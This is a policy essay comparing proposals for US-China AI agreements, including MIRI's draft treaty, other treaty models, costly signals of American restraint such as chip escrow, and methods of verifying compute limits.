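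The draft partly makes up for this by helping both countries find out the truth for themselves. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, and each government would also gather its own intelligence. Members would have to protect informants and offer them asylum. The accuser might therefore be confident of its case without a verdict, but other countries would have only its word to rely on.

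### The chemical weapons model

Scher and colleagues took much of this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and now has 193 parties. The convention gives an accused state ten days to answer a request for clarification. Its Executive Council, with 41 elected members, can help the parties settle a dispute, urge them to choose a procedure and recommend a deadline. It takes serious cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

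The convention also lets the parties to a dispute take it to the International Court of Justice if both agree, and lets the Council ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the General Assembly authorises the request. MIRI's draft provides for neither. The lack of joint referral matters little, since a government that feared losing would refuse to go to the Court. The lack of advisory opinions is a greater loss, because they do not need the accused's consent and would have given other countries a legal view from outside the US and Chinese governments.

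The draft also reverses the convention's rule on challenge inspections. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the draft, an inspection goes ahead only if every Council member approves, including the accused if it has a seat.

States have made little use of even the convention's stronger rule. In the convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection. In 2021, 45 countries used the ten-day procedure to question Russia about the nerve-agent poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied in time, but Western governments complained that it had not answered their questions.

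The convention has done better at getting states to destroy the weapons they declared. The United States finished in 2023, eleven years after the final deadline, and its rivals did not treat the delay as a threat. A country with nuclear weapons gains little from keeping chemical ones. A government that stopped a large training run a few months late might gain much more, and its rivals could not safely be as patient.

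### Force without prior approval

Under Article XII of MIRI's draft, a party may attack without asking the Council first if it has "credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The target may be a country that never joined. The attacker does not have to show that the developer intended to build superintelligence, because the draft presumes this intent whenever a developer exceeds the training limits without permission.

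The permitted measures include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the attacker must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians where practical and publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured attack that meets these requirements.

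The Council reviews each attack afterwards and can penalise any that was unnecessary or disproportionate. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could judge the evidence, carry out the attack and then block any finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues argue that states would attack in these circumstances even without a rule, and that an explicit rule deters violators better and sets conditions on the use of force. Stating the rule publicly could help, because a government that knows exactly what its attacker wants to destroy is less likely to mistake a raid for the start of a larger war.

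The promise not to retaliate is much harder to rely on, because a government would have to keep it just after someone had bombed its territory. Countries outside the treaty would not have made the promise at all. The legal basis for such a strike is also doubtful. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is far from one. Lawyers also disagree about how far the article covers attacks that have not begun.

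The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet worm, the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case the targets belonged to a much weaker country without nuclear weapons.

### Leaving the treaty

A party could withdraw if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests, a condition common in arms control treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to the Council's approved custodians abroad, or make them permanently unusable. The remaining parties could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence.

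These terms would be hardest on a country that left because its rival was cheating. It would have to give up its chips while the rival kept its own, and trust the rival not to take advantage. A government that foresaw this might decide not to join.

A government set on building superintelligence would have no reason to give a year's notice. It could expel the inspectors from a data centre it already had. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s would reach the training limit in under three hours and a hundred times the limit in about 12 days. Destroying the world's AI chips would delay a violator, perhaps for a decade or more, because it would first have to rebuild the chip industry. Scher and colleagues decided against that because people would also lose the benefits of existing AI.

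The draft acknowledges that its withdrawal clause goes further than those in past treaties and would be difficult to enforce. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and kept its weapons despite Security Council sanctions. The United States or China could withstand far more pressure than North Korea. The draft therefore mentions stronger barriers that negotiators could add, such as off-switches that the countries would place in each other's chips.

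### A disputed training run

Suppose Chinese intelligence suspects that a warehouse in Texas holds 2,000 undeclared H100s, and that someone there has been training a model for a month. At the speed the draft assumes, that many chips would reach the limit in about six days, so the run would already be about five times the limit. China notifies the United States and the Council. The United States acknowledges the complaint the next day, and on the fifth day replies that the building is an ordinary data centre. China then requests a challenge inspection.

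If an American company had hidden the chips from its own government, Washington would probably agree. The inspectors could count the chips and question the staff. The company might have erased its records and sent a copy of the model elsewhere, but the American government could seize the hardware, search for the copy and accept extra monitoring. The procedure would help by showing China that the government itself was not cheating.

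If the American government had ordered the run, it could refuse. The Council would then not authorise an inspection or make a finding. China could publish its evidence, but this might expose its sources, and other governments might not believe it. China could also impose sanctions, start its own secret programme, withdraw from the treaty and lose its chips, or attack the warehouse.

China's response would depend on how much power it expects to shift. If it thinks the model will give the United States only a small advantage, it could safely protest and keep watching. If it expects a decisive strategic advantage, waiting would be dangerous, and the run would grow by another 10²⁴ FLOP every six days while the two sides argued. If China attacked, the United States would deny that the action was measured or necessary, and the Council would be deadlocked again. Each government would then act on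 its own judgement, roughly as it would have under MAIM.

Under the web version, eight of the 15 council members could order the inspection. Their vote would not get inspectors into the warehouse. But if Washington still refused to let them in, every member would know that the United States had broken the treaty, and China would find it easier to gather support for sanctions.

The result would probably be different if the warehouse were in Brazil. The United States and China would both want the run stopped and would have no reason to protect the violator. They could cut off Brazil's chip supply and threaten sanctions or force that it could not match. MIRI expects the two countries to bring most others into the treaty, which seems plausible for weaker states.

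### Limits that lose their meaning

Governments care about what a model can do, and its FLOP count is only a rough guide to that because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a little more than four years after the treaty began, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as one that took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Sixteen H100s, which need no monitoring, could complete that run in about a week.

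Progress can also come in jumps. The same study estimates that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. This restriction is much harder to enforce than a limit on large data centres, since developing a new method might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers. A state that secretly found one could train a stronger model with too few chips for anyone to notice.

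The head of the technical body could lower the limit at once if waiting would be dangerous. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and either member could block approval. Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against pressure to weaken the treaty. It provides that protection only if an unchanged limit stays equally strict. If training becomes three times more efficient in a year, a state that blocks a lower limit for that year has in effect tripled the old one. The state with the best training methods would gain most from blocking the change.

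Negotiators could reverse this default, as they did with snapback. The limit could fall by a fixed factor each year unless both governments voted to keep it unchanged. If progress had stopped, both would have a reason to do so, since a needlessly low limit would hurt their own industries.

Governments would first have to agree on a starting threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals whose main thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference equal to more than eight years of progress at the same rate. One proposal would have governments review its threshold at least once a year, and another every couple of months.

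The draft also focuses on training and leaves governments largely free to run existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not find it obvious that those models could do much to advance AI research. Laboratories now use their models to do so, so a treaty signed today would also need to control what people do with finished models. The draft warns that this would require more intrusive inspection.

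### How fear could hold the treaty together

MIRI's draft has an important advantage over a court that rules after power has shifted, because its limits on training are meant to keep the shift small. This is Chadefaux's remedy for the commitment problem. The United States would give up the most, and Scher and colleagues accept that it would lose its technological lead.

The drafters expect governments to sign only after becoming much more afraid of superintelligence. A government that thought it would lose control of such a system would gain nothing by building it first, so the treaty could be close to self-enforcing. The draft's commentary calls the incentive to cheat "illusory". But this depends on each government believing it would lose control, and some leaders may be more confident than others that they could keep it.

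Suppose a government values sole control of superintelligence at 100 and would lose 1,000 if the system escaped its control. If it puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent, building the system is worth −10 on average, and the government should keep the treaty. At 5 percent, building it is worth 45, and the treaty would need a penalty of more than 45 to hold.

The treaty is supposed to give researchers time to make superintelligence safe. If they succeed, the estimated danger will fall, and governments will again want to be the first to build it. So the temptation to break the treaty could be greatest just as it achieves its aim. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might by then lift the restrictions in favour of a single, globally monitored project. Governments would have to agree on who controlled that project even though each had a strong reason to start its own.

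No government is close to accepting these terms. MIRI envisions reaching them in stages, starting with joint declarations, then secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only later binding limits. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 is an early step in that sequence, before either side gives up any power.

### Other judges and other penalties

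Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which work on a model would pause only if AI safety institutes judged its risk unacceptable. These institutes, public bodies that several governments have created to examine advanced systems, would set a compute threshold and test each model above it during development. The states that had joined the treaty would have to enforce any pause.

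This rule would go out of date more slowly than a simple FLOP limit because the institutes would examine what a model can do. But for the most sensitive tests, an institute may only have access to models developed in its own country, so other governments would have to accept its results. An American institute might have to stop a project that the American government was relying on. China had no single official institute when the proposal appeared in 2025, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. Britain's institute has warned that current tests cannot certify a system as safe, so an institute under pressure could interpret the results generously.

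The institutes would test for loss of control, other malfunctions and malicious use. A system that obeyed its government perfectly and gave it military dominance might pass all these tests. The treaty could therefore reduce the risk of an accident but do little to ease the fear that a rival will become too strong.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade restrictions to enforce agreed standards. A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulators enforced the standards. National regulators would deal directly with companies, so foreign inspectors would see fewer company secrets. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries chips. In the strictest version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own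 law to be certified.

Governments often leave others to bear the cost of imposing sanctions. The strict version makes this harder, because a government would have to change its law to avoid taking part. It could be effective against a country that depends on foreign customers and chips. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others might follow. That danger would grow if one country developed far better AI than the rest, because its customers would lose more by shutting it out and it would need them less. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a country could keep its certificate while its army trained a system of any size.

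*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) goes furthest in separating dispute settlement from political decisions. The paper, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a broad treaty with more detailed protocols on particular problems. The protocol on public safety could create a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to monitor compliance and an adjudication mechanism for disputes. The least risky systems would face no international rules, and riskier ones would need a licence. Very risky ones could exist only in a joint international laboratory, and states would ban the most dangerous until they could be made safe.

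A separate tribunal could rule against the United States or China without that country's vote, whereas MIRI's Council could not. The tribunal would still depend on governments to supply evidence and carry out its decisions, and a powerful state could reject a ruling, as in the Nicaragua and South China Sea cases. The joint laboratory might reduce the need for such rulings by keeping any one country from controlling the strongest systems, but the host country might be able to seize it.

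Cass-Beggs and colleagues also argue that governments are more likely to accept and honour a promise to share AI's gains if they make it before the gains arrive. They are probably right about acceptance, since nobody yet knows who will gain most. But the commitment problem still applies to honouring the promise, because the winner may be strong enough to keep everything once the gains arrive.

Most AI developers are private companies, and Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, suggests learning from the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide. That court takes a case only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly, a rule called complementarity. Its members also have detailed duties to help with investigations and arrests. Similar rules could stop a developer that broke an AI ban in one country from profiting from the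 result in another. Pearce would add penalties like the fines in the European Union's AI Act, which can reach €35 million or, for large companies, 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

Pearce does not present the court as a model. It cannot try companies, and governments are unlikely to give an international criminal court power over AI. Neither the United States nor China has joined the existing one, and in 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges. International prosecutions could help a government that wanted to keep its word but struggled to control its companies. They would help little if the government backed the project, because it could withhold evidence and protect the people responsible.

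| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Penalty or other consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China, by consensus; each party decides for itself whether to use force | Monitoring of chips, challenge inspections, intelligence and informants | More monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions or attack |
| Web version of the draft (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) | A 15-member council, by majority; each party decides for itself whether to use force | Much the same, with an international agency doing the monitoring | The same |
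| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | AI safety institutes | Tests of models, and audits of developers' security and management | A pause in development, which each state enforces |
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | An International AI Organization | Reviews of each country's laws and regulators | Loss of export markets and chip supplies |
| Framework convention (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | A political council, with a separate mechanism for disputes | An agency's monitoring and a commission's scientific advice | Licensing, transfer to a joint laboratory or a ban, depending on risk |
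| Lessons from the International Criminal Court (Pearce) | National authorities first, with international oversight if they fail | Investigations with which other states must cooperate | Penalties on developers |

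## How a leading state could show restraint

The draft treaties would need at least two governments to agree on limits, but a state that is ahead in AI could also try to reassure its rivals on its own. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could do this. They define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as deciding not to, even though AI would make it easy. The United States would still build the technology, but it would try to make its promise of restraint believable enough that no rival started a preventive war.

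Patell and Guest doubt that AI will give any state such an advantage, but a rival that feared this advantage might still attack. They argue that restraint would benefit the United States, since even a war it won would do it severe harm. They also note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

American companies develop the most advanced AI systems, but foreign governments may not distinguish these companies from the state. When DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, built a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power. A promise of restraint by the American government would therefore have to cover what the government might do with the companies' technology.

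### Why a promise may not last

One of the two obstacles Patell and Guest describe is the power shift problem, in which a penalty large enough to restrain a state today may be trivial once AI has made that state much richer and stronger. A trillion dollars would matter less to a country whose economy had grown tenfold, and so would other governments' disapproval if the country no longer needed them.

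The type shift problem is that a state's leaders and their aims can change. A president who does not want to use AI to dominate other countries may have a successor who does, or may become more ambitious once domination looks achievable. No leader has ever held that much power, so a rival has little evidence of how anyone would behave with it.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A government can try to overcome these doubts with a costly signal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it goes back on them. Patell and Guest use a broader definition, which includes costs that a state pays whatever it does later.

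| Signal | When the state pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The state pays nothing | A public promise that voters and allies expect it to keep |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | The upkeep of a military base in an ally's country |
| Reducible costs | At once | The state recovers what it paid | A deposit held by a third party |

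They test each kind of signal in a simple game. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only its own government knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the leading state gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a preventive war, an aggressive state would gain 100 from domination, a restrained state would gain nothing from it, and the rival would lose 100 if dominated.

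A state can tie its hands by making a promise that carries a large penalty if broken. Suppose an aggressive state would gain 100 by breaking its promise once it has an advantage. If the penalty is at least 100, it has no reason to break the promise. Aggressive and non-aggressive states would both make this promise, so the rival would not learn which kind it faced, but it would be safe either way. If the penalty is only 60, an aggressive state can make the promise, wait for its advantage and still gain 40 by breaking it.

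Most of that penalty would be damage to the state's reputation, and Patell and Guest think this would probably be too small to hold it to its promise. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gains from it. Foreign disapproval would matter less after the power shift. Still, a country that ruled by force would lose the goodwill it could have earned by simply becoming richer and more inventive than its rivals. Karl Mueller of RAND adds, in a chapter of the Perry World House volume, that reputations change slowly. Foreign audiences can nearly always find something that confirms their suspicions, and they believe actions over words.

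Sunk costs are even less useful. In the example, a restrained state that sends no signal loses 20 in a war, so it would spend up to 20 to be left alone. An aggressive state would spend up to 120, because it would avoid the same war and also gain 100 from domination. It would therefore copy any spending that a restrained state could justify, and the rival would learn nothing. Mobilising troops can show a willingness to fight because a bluffing state has less to gain from it than a determined one, but a state that lies about its restraint has more to gain from being believed than one that is telling the truth.

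Instalment costs fail for the same reason. If the leading state must keep bearing them whether or not it attacks, they do not change what it will want to do once it has its advantage. An aggressive state would accept them to be left alone until then.

Reducible costs are more promising because they depend on what the state does. It could deposit something worth 100 and get it back only by showing restraint. As with tying hands, this works if the deposit is worth at least as much as domination, but the penalty doesn't depend on disapproval from voters or foreign governments. In the model, the leading state also loses its deposit if the rival attacks first. A real agreement would need a different rule, so that a leading state that is attacked doesn't lose its deposit on top of suffering damage from the war.

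Patell and Guest then consider a restrained state that might turn aggressive after sending its signal. The rival holds back only if the chance of this is no greater than the cost of war divided by the loss from being dominated, a ratio of 20 percent in this example. Suppose each new American president had a 10 percent chance of being willing to dominate other countries. The chance that at least one would be willing is 19 percent over the next two presidents and 27 percent over the next three. A rival might therefore hold back if it considered only the next two presidents, but go to war if it considered the next three.

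If the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint would deter even an aggressive state, a change of leader should make no difference, since an aggressive successor would face the same penalty. A change does matter if a successor might value domination more than anyone expected when the penalty was set, or if the rival was relying on the character of the present leaders.

### Holding a state's chips in escrow

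Patell and Guest's main example of a reducible cost is escrow, in which an independent third party holds assets for the parties to an agreement. The United States could hand over money, other assets or computing power, and would forfeit them if it trampled on a rival's interests.

A deposit deters aggression only if the probability of losing it, multiplied by its value, exceeds the gain from aggression. Suppose a state has deposited $500 billion and would have an 80 percent chance of losing it if it attacked. Its expected loss is $400 billion, enough to deter an attack that would gain it $300 billion. If AI raises the gain to $3 trillion, the deposit would have to exceed $3.75 trillion. If AI also makes the state so strong that its chance of losing the deposit falls to 20 percent, the required deposit rises to $15 trillion, roughly half of what the American economy produces in a year.

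Deciding when the state should get its deposit back is difficult. If the agreement sets a date, an aggressive state can wait and attack the day after. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that the state can keep using while someone else holds it. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it had little control, and use them remotely to train and run its systems. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Because the United States could keep using the chips, it could leave them there indefinitely. This fits Mueller's view that rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well.

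Alternatively, the third party could return the deposit a fixed time after American AI reached some agreed level. That would give rivals a limited period of safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

A deposit small enough for Congress to accept may also be too small to deter a state that AI has made far richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using something that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips have some advantage over money, because computing power should become more valuable as AI does. But old chips lose value as better ones appear, so the United States would have to keep adding new ones. It could also weaken the deposit by building more data centres at home or copying its finished models there.

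A state with a decisive advantage might also take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest suggest a partial remedy, in which the host destroys the chips as soon as it sees an attack on a rival. The United States would then have to overcome the host and the rival at once, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

Escrow also depends on a third party, the host, to decide whether the United States has broken its promise. That would be easy after a missile attack but much harder after a cyberattack that the American government denied. China would not trust a close American ally to destroy the chips, while the United States would worry that a more independent host might seize them on a false accusation. The host might also copy the models running on the chips. In 2026 the American government was tightening its control over who could use chips in foreign data centres, so it was moving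 away from this kind of arrangement.

### Making aggression impossible

A state could try to make itself incapable of aggression, rather than making aggression harmful to its own interests. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might guarantee that its AI systems lacked certain capabilities, such as designing decisive new weapons, or that they would refuse to use them even when ordered to. It could possibly do this with hardware locks or by training AI systems to follow treaties. A rival that was certain of the guarantee would be completely reassured, because a later president could not break it.

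But it would be very hard to make a rival that certain. The rival would have to know that the restrictions worked on every system it had heard about, and that there were no secret systems without them. A restricted system might also make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons without its help. It might also help build a successor without restrictions. Passing the restrictions on to every later system could prevent this, but would make it harder to correct mistakes in how those systems behave.

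The guarantee could instead cover weapons. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack, so its owner could not use it to strike first. These weapons would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, since rivals would otherwise worry about the rest. They would also have to be hard to fool, because the United States might fake an attack to unlock them, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler restriction, such as making a missile switch off when it enters a particular country's airspace, would be harder to trick because it depends only on the missile's location.

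Patell and Guest also consider a mechanism that would automatically disable important American assets, for example by cutting power to military data centres, if it detected an American first strike. They compare it to the snapback of sanctions in the Iran agreement. An override, like the Security Council's power to keep those sanctions lifted, would protect the United States from a false alarm, but a state with a decisive advantage might use it to escape the penalty.

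### Domestic law as a signal

All these mechanisms would need new technology or an extraordinary surrender of sovereignty. The United States could change its own laws much sooner. Its constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without asking first. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of starting hostilities and to end them within 60 days unless Congress approves them. Government lawyers argued that the bombing of Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities", and that the 2018 strikes on Syria were not "war in the constitutional sense".

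A law requiring the president to consult Congress before any first strike would be one way to commit to restraint. A president who ignored it would face more opposition at home, and the debate might give a rival warning. But the law would have to cover attacks by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. A bill introduced in 2014, which never passed, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were likely to last more than a week.

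Covert action would be another way around Congress. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation begins, but in "extraordinary circumstances" may inform just eight senior members. If the president gives no advance notice, the law requires only a report "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a fixed deadline. They would also end the waivers that let the Pentagon hide details of its most secret programmes from most of Congress, at least for weapons developed with AI. The change could backfire if rivals took it as a sign that such weapons were nearly ready.

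The government could also appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. These measures would require no new technology, but a later president could replace the officials, and Congress could repeal the laws or approve the attack. They are therefore most useful as evidence of what the United States currently intends.

### When partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest accept that restraint would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States both would gain a decisive strategic advantage and wanted to use it. They think rivals are more likely to be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain one, and whether it would use that advantage against them. In that case, restraint only has to reduce the perceived danger enough that war no longer looks worthwhile.

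Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 50 percent chance that it would use it to dominate the rival. The overall risk is 15 percent. The rival would not start a war in which it would lose half of everything it had. But a limited attack on data centres that removed the danger would look worthwhile, with an expected loss of about 11 percent, as in the earlier sabotage example. If American restraint lowered the last estimate from 50 to 30 percent, the overall risk would fall to 9 percent, and the rival would do better not to attack.

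A rival that was certain about American capabilities would be much harder to reassure. The same measures would then lower the overall risk only from 50 to 30 percent, and the limited attack would still look worthwhile.

Patell and Guest add that the reassurance may not have to last forever. A rival that expects to catch up in ten years needs to feel safe only until then.

This argument is persuasive for the present, but the uncertainty it relies on may disappear as the technology advances. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Guest works, American projects probably cannot keep their technical progress secret from Chinese spies. China's beliefs about that progress would then stay fairly accurate, although more of its influential figures appear to doubt current methods than their American counterparts do. If a decisive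 advantage were near, China might become more certain of the danger just when it most needed reassurance. A promise of restraint also does not address the danger that the United States could lose control of a superintelligent system, which IAPS notes would be no better for China than American domination.

### Whether rivals would believe it

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. It models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance to strike first makes the competition worse. In such a game, American restraint would have to reduce what China gains from sabotage, because evidence of good intentions would not be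 enough. Root finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could make cooperation possible.

American critics may object that restraint rewards a government that would not reciprocate. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, argues that China favours international AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". This objection is stronger against a treaty than against unilateral restraint, which does not rely on a Chinese promise. But Patell and Guest acknowledge that if the United States could make binding promises about AI, rivals might try to coerce it into making more, including some it should refuse.

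American conduct in 2026 also made a promise of restraint harder to believe. In January, *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, noted that the United States had carried out overseas raids and threatened to seize land during the first year of President Trump's second term. The next month, the United States attacked Iran during negotiations. A Chinese official who judged the United States by its actions would have little reason to expect restraint from a much stronger America.

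CSIS uses "restraint" in an older and broader sense to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy at home. Under such a policy, the United States would worry less about Chinese progress in AI as long as that progress did not threaten American territory, and it could rely less on punitive trade measures. This might reassure China more than a promise about future weapons, because China would benefit immediately. But the policy would not solve the power shift problem, because the United States could reverse it after gaining a large lead.

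In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States avoid using new AI capabilities to subjugate others. He thinks the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and he puts more weight on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand an attack and retaliate. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. If he is right, stability would depend much less on promises of restraint, because each step would tempt the leader only a little and leave rivals time to respond.

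Frelinger and Mueller likewise want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against weapons that rivals develop with AI. But Mueller warns that a state cannot both protect itself as fully as possible and stay vulnerable enough to reassure others. Chips held in a foreign country, for example, would be easier for rivals to attack. He thinks other measures, such as backup capacity and better ways to identify attackers, would protect the United States without threatening China much. He also advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AI will do for its military power. But he doubts the American government could control the message, because AI companies attract investors by promising dramatic results.

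## Technical guarantees: verification, locked hardware and AI that follows treaties

A promise of restraint is hard to believe because the government that makes it, or the next one, can change its mind. Some researchers hope to build part of the promise into chips and AI systems, so that a change of mind would matter less. Their proposals aim to detect a breach, penalise it or make it impossible. Detection lets other states know about a breach, but a state that has grown strong enough may not care about being found out. Only penalties and technical barriers directly address the commitment problem. Either could serve as what Katzke and Futerman call a commitment device, which changes a state's payoffs so that restraint is its best choice even if its rival cheats.

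### What states could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for states to check each other's large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would need to know whether a state's account of its declared chips is true and whether it has any undeclared chips.

Three of the methods depend on equipment. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips ran. Devices on the cables between chips could intercept data and compare it with the declared work. Sensors such as power meters could measure how heavily a data centre was being used, while inspectors re-ran samples of the declared work elsewhere to check whether it accounted for the total. The other methods are whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and espionage.

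Baker and colleagues call these methods layers because each could eventually verify compliance without the others. If each had only a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, and they failed independently, all six together would expose it 88 percent of the time. The three that depend on people would together expose it 66 percent of the time. In practice their failures would be linked, because a small and loyal staff would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

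Verification methods that depend on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical ones until researchers have made much more progress. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 hardware measures and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

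No one has yet built a working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters and another four years to get them into wide enough use, a total of five and a half to eight years. If training methods keep becoming three times more efficient each year, the rate cited in MIRI's draft treaty, the computation needed for a given capability will have fallen at least 400-fold by then.

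Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for verification technology until it is ready. Inspectors could already visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras.

| Measure | How ready it is | What it does about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes, interviews and espionage | States already use them in other fields | Detects it |
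| Inspectors, cameras and power meters on site | Available now | Detects it |
| Software that recognises AI training | Works where the operator cooperates | Detects it |
| Protected areas in chips that run only approved code | On sale, but may not withstand a determined state | Detects it |
| Network taps and tamper-resistant meters made for treaties | Need more research | Detects it |
| Chips that refuse forbidden work | Proposed, with no working prototype | Prevents it |
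| Chips that stop without a foreign licence | Proposed, with no working prototype | Penalises it |
| AI agents that refuse to break a treaty | Proposed, and today's agents are too unreliable | Prevents it |

Undeclared chips are the hardest part of verification. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that states could track newly made chips, because very few companies can produce them, and could control the chips in monitored facilities. But they think the search for existing hidden chips will be the first of these measures to fail as violations require fewer chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

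Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At the chip speed MIRI's draft agreement assumes, a site just below that size would reach the agreement's training limit in little more than a day. Whistleblowers and spies would have to find such sites, and smaller sites leave fewer clues.

### Why inspection can be a threat

Inspection can make the inspected state less safe. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. A rival that inspects closely enough to rule out cheating also learns other things, such as where to aim and which forces are weak, and may then gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because without this risk an honest state could let its rival inspect.

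After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and that it was not hiding weapons. The obstruction prolonged suspicion and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown its military weaknesses. Limits on battleships were easier to agree on because spies could check them without permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

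Their model also shows how much detection an agreement needs. A state receives a reward for complying and loses it if it is found to be arming. Suppose the reward is worth 20, and a year of secret arming costs 2 and has a 10 percent chance of producing a weapon worth 100. Cheating then gains the state 8 on average, before any loss of the reward. The state loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then knows it cheated, or if the attempt fails and its rival discovers it. To deter cheating, the rival must discover at least a third of failed attempts.

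If the weapon is worth 200, the rival must discover 89 percent of attempts to build it. Above 220, even certain discovery is not enough, because the reward for compliance is too small to outweigh the chance of success. Frequent checks help by giving each attempt less time to succeed. At a value of 200, checking every six months lowers the required discovery rate from 89 percent to about 42 percent. This favours continuous monitoring of data centres over occasional visits. But if AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, that advantage might be worth more than any possible reward for compliance.

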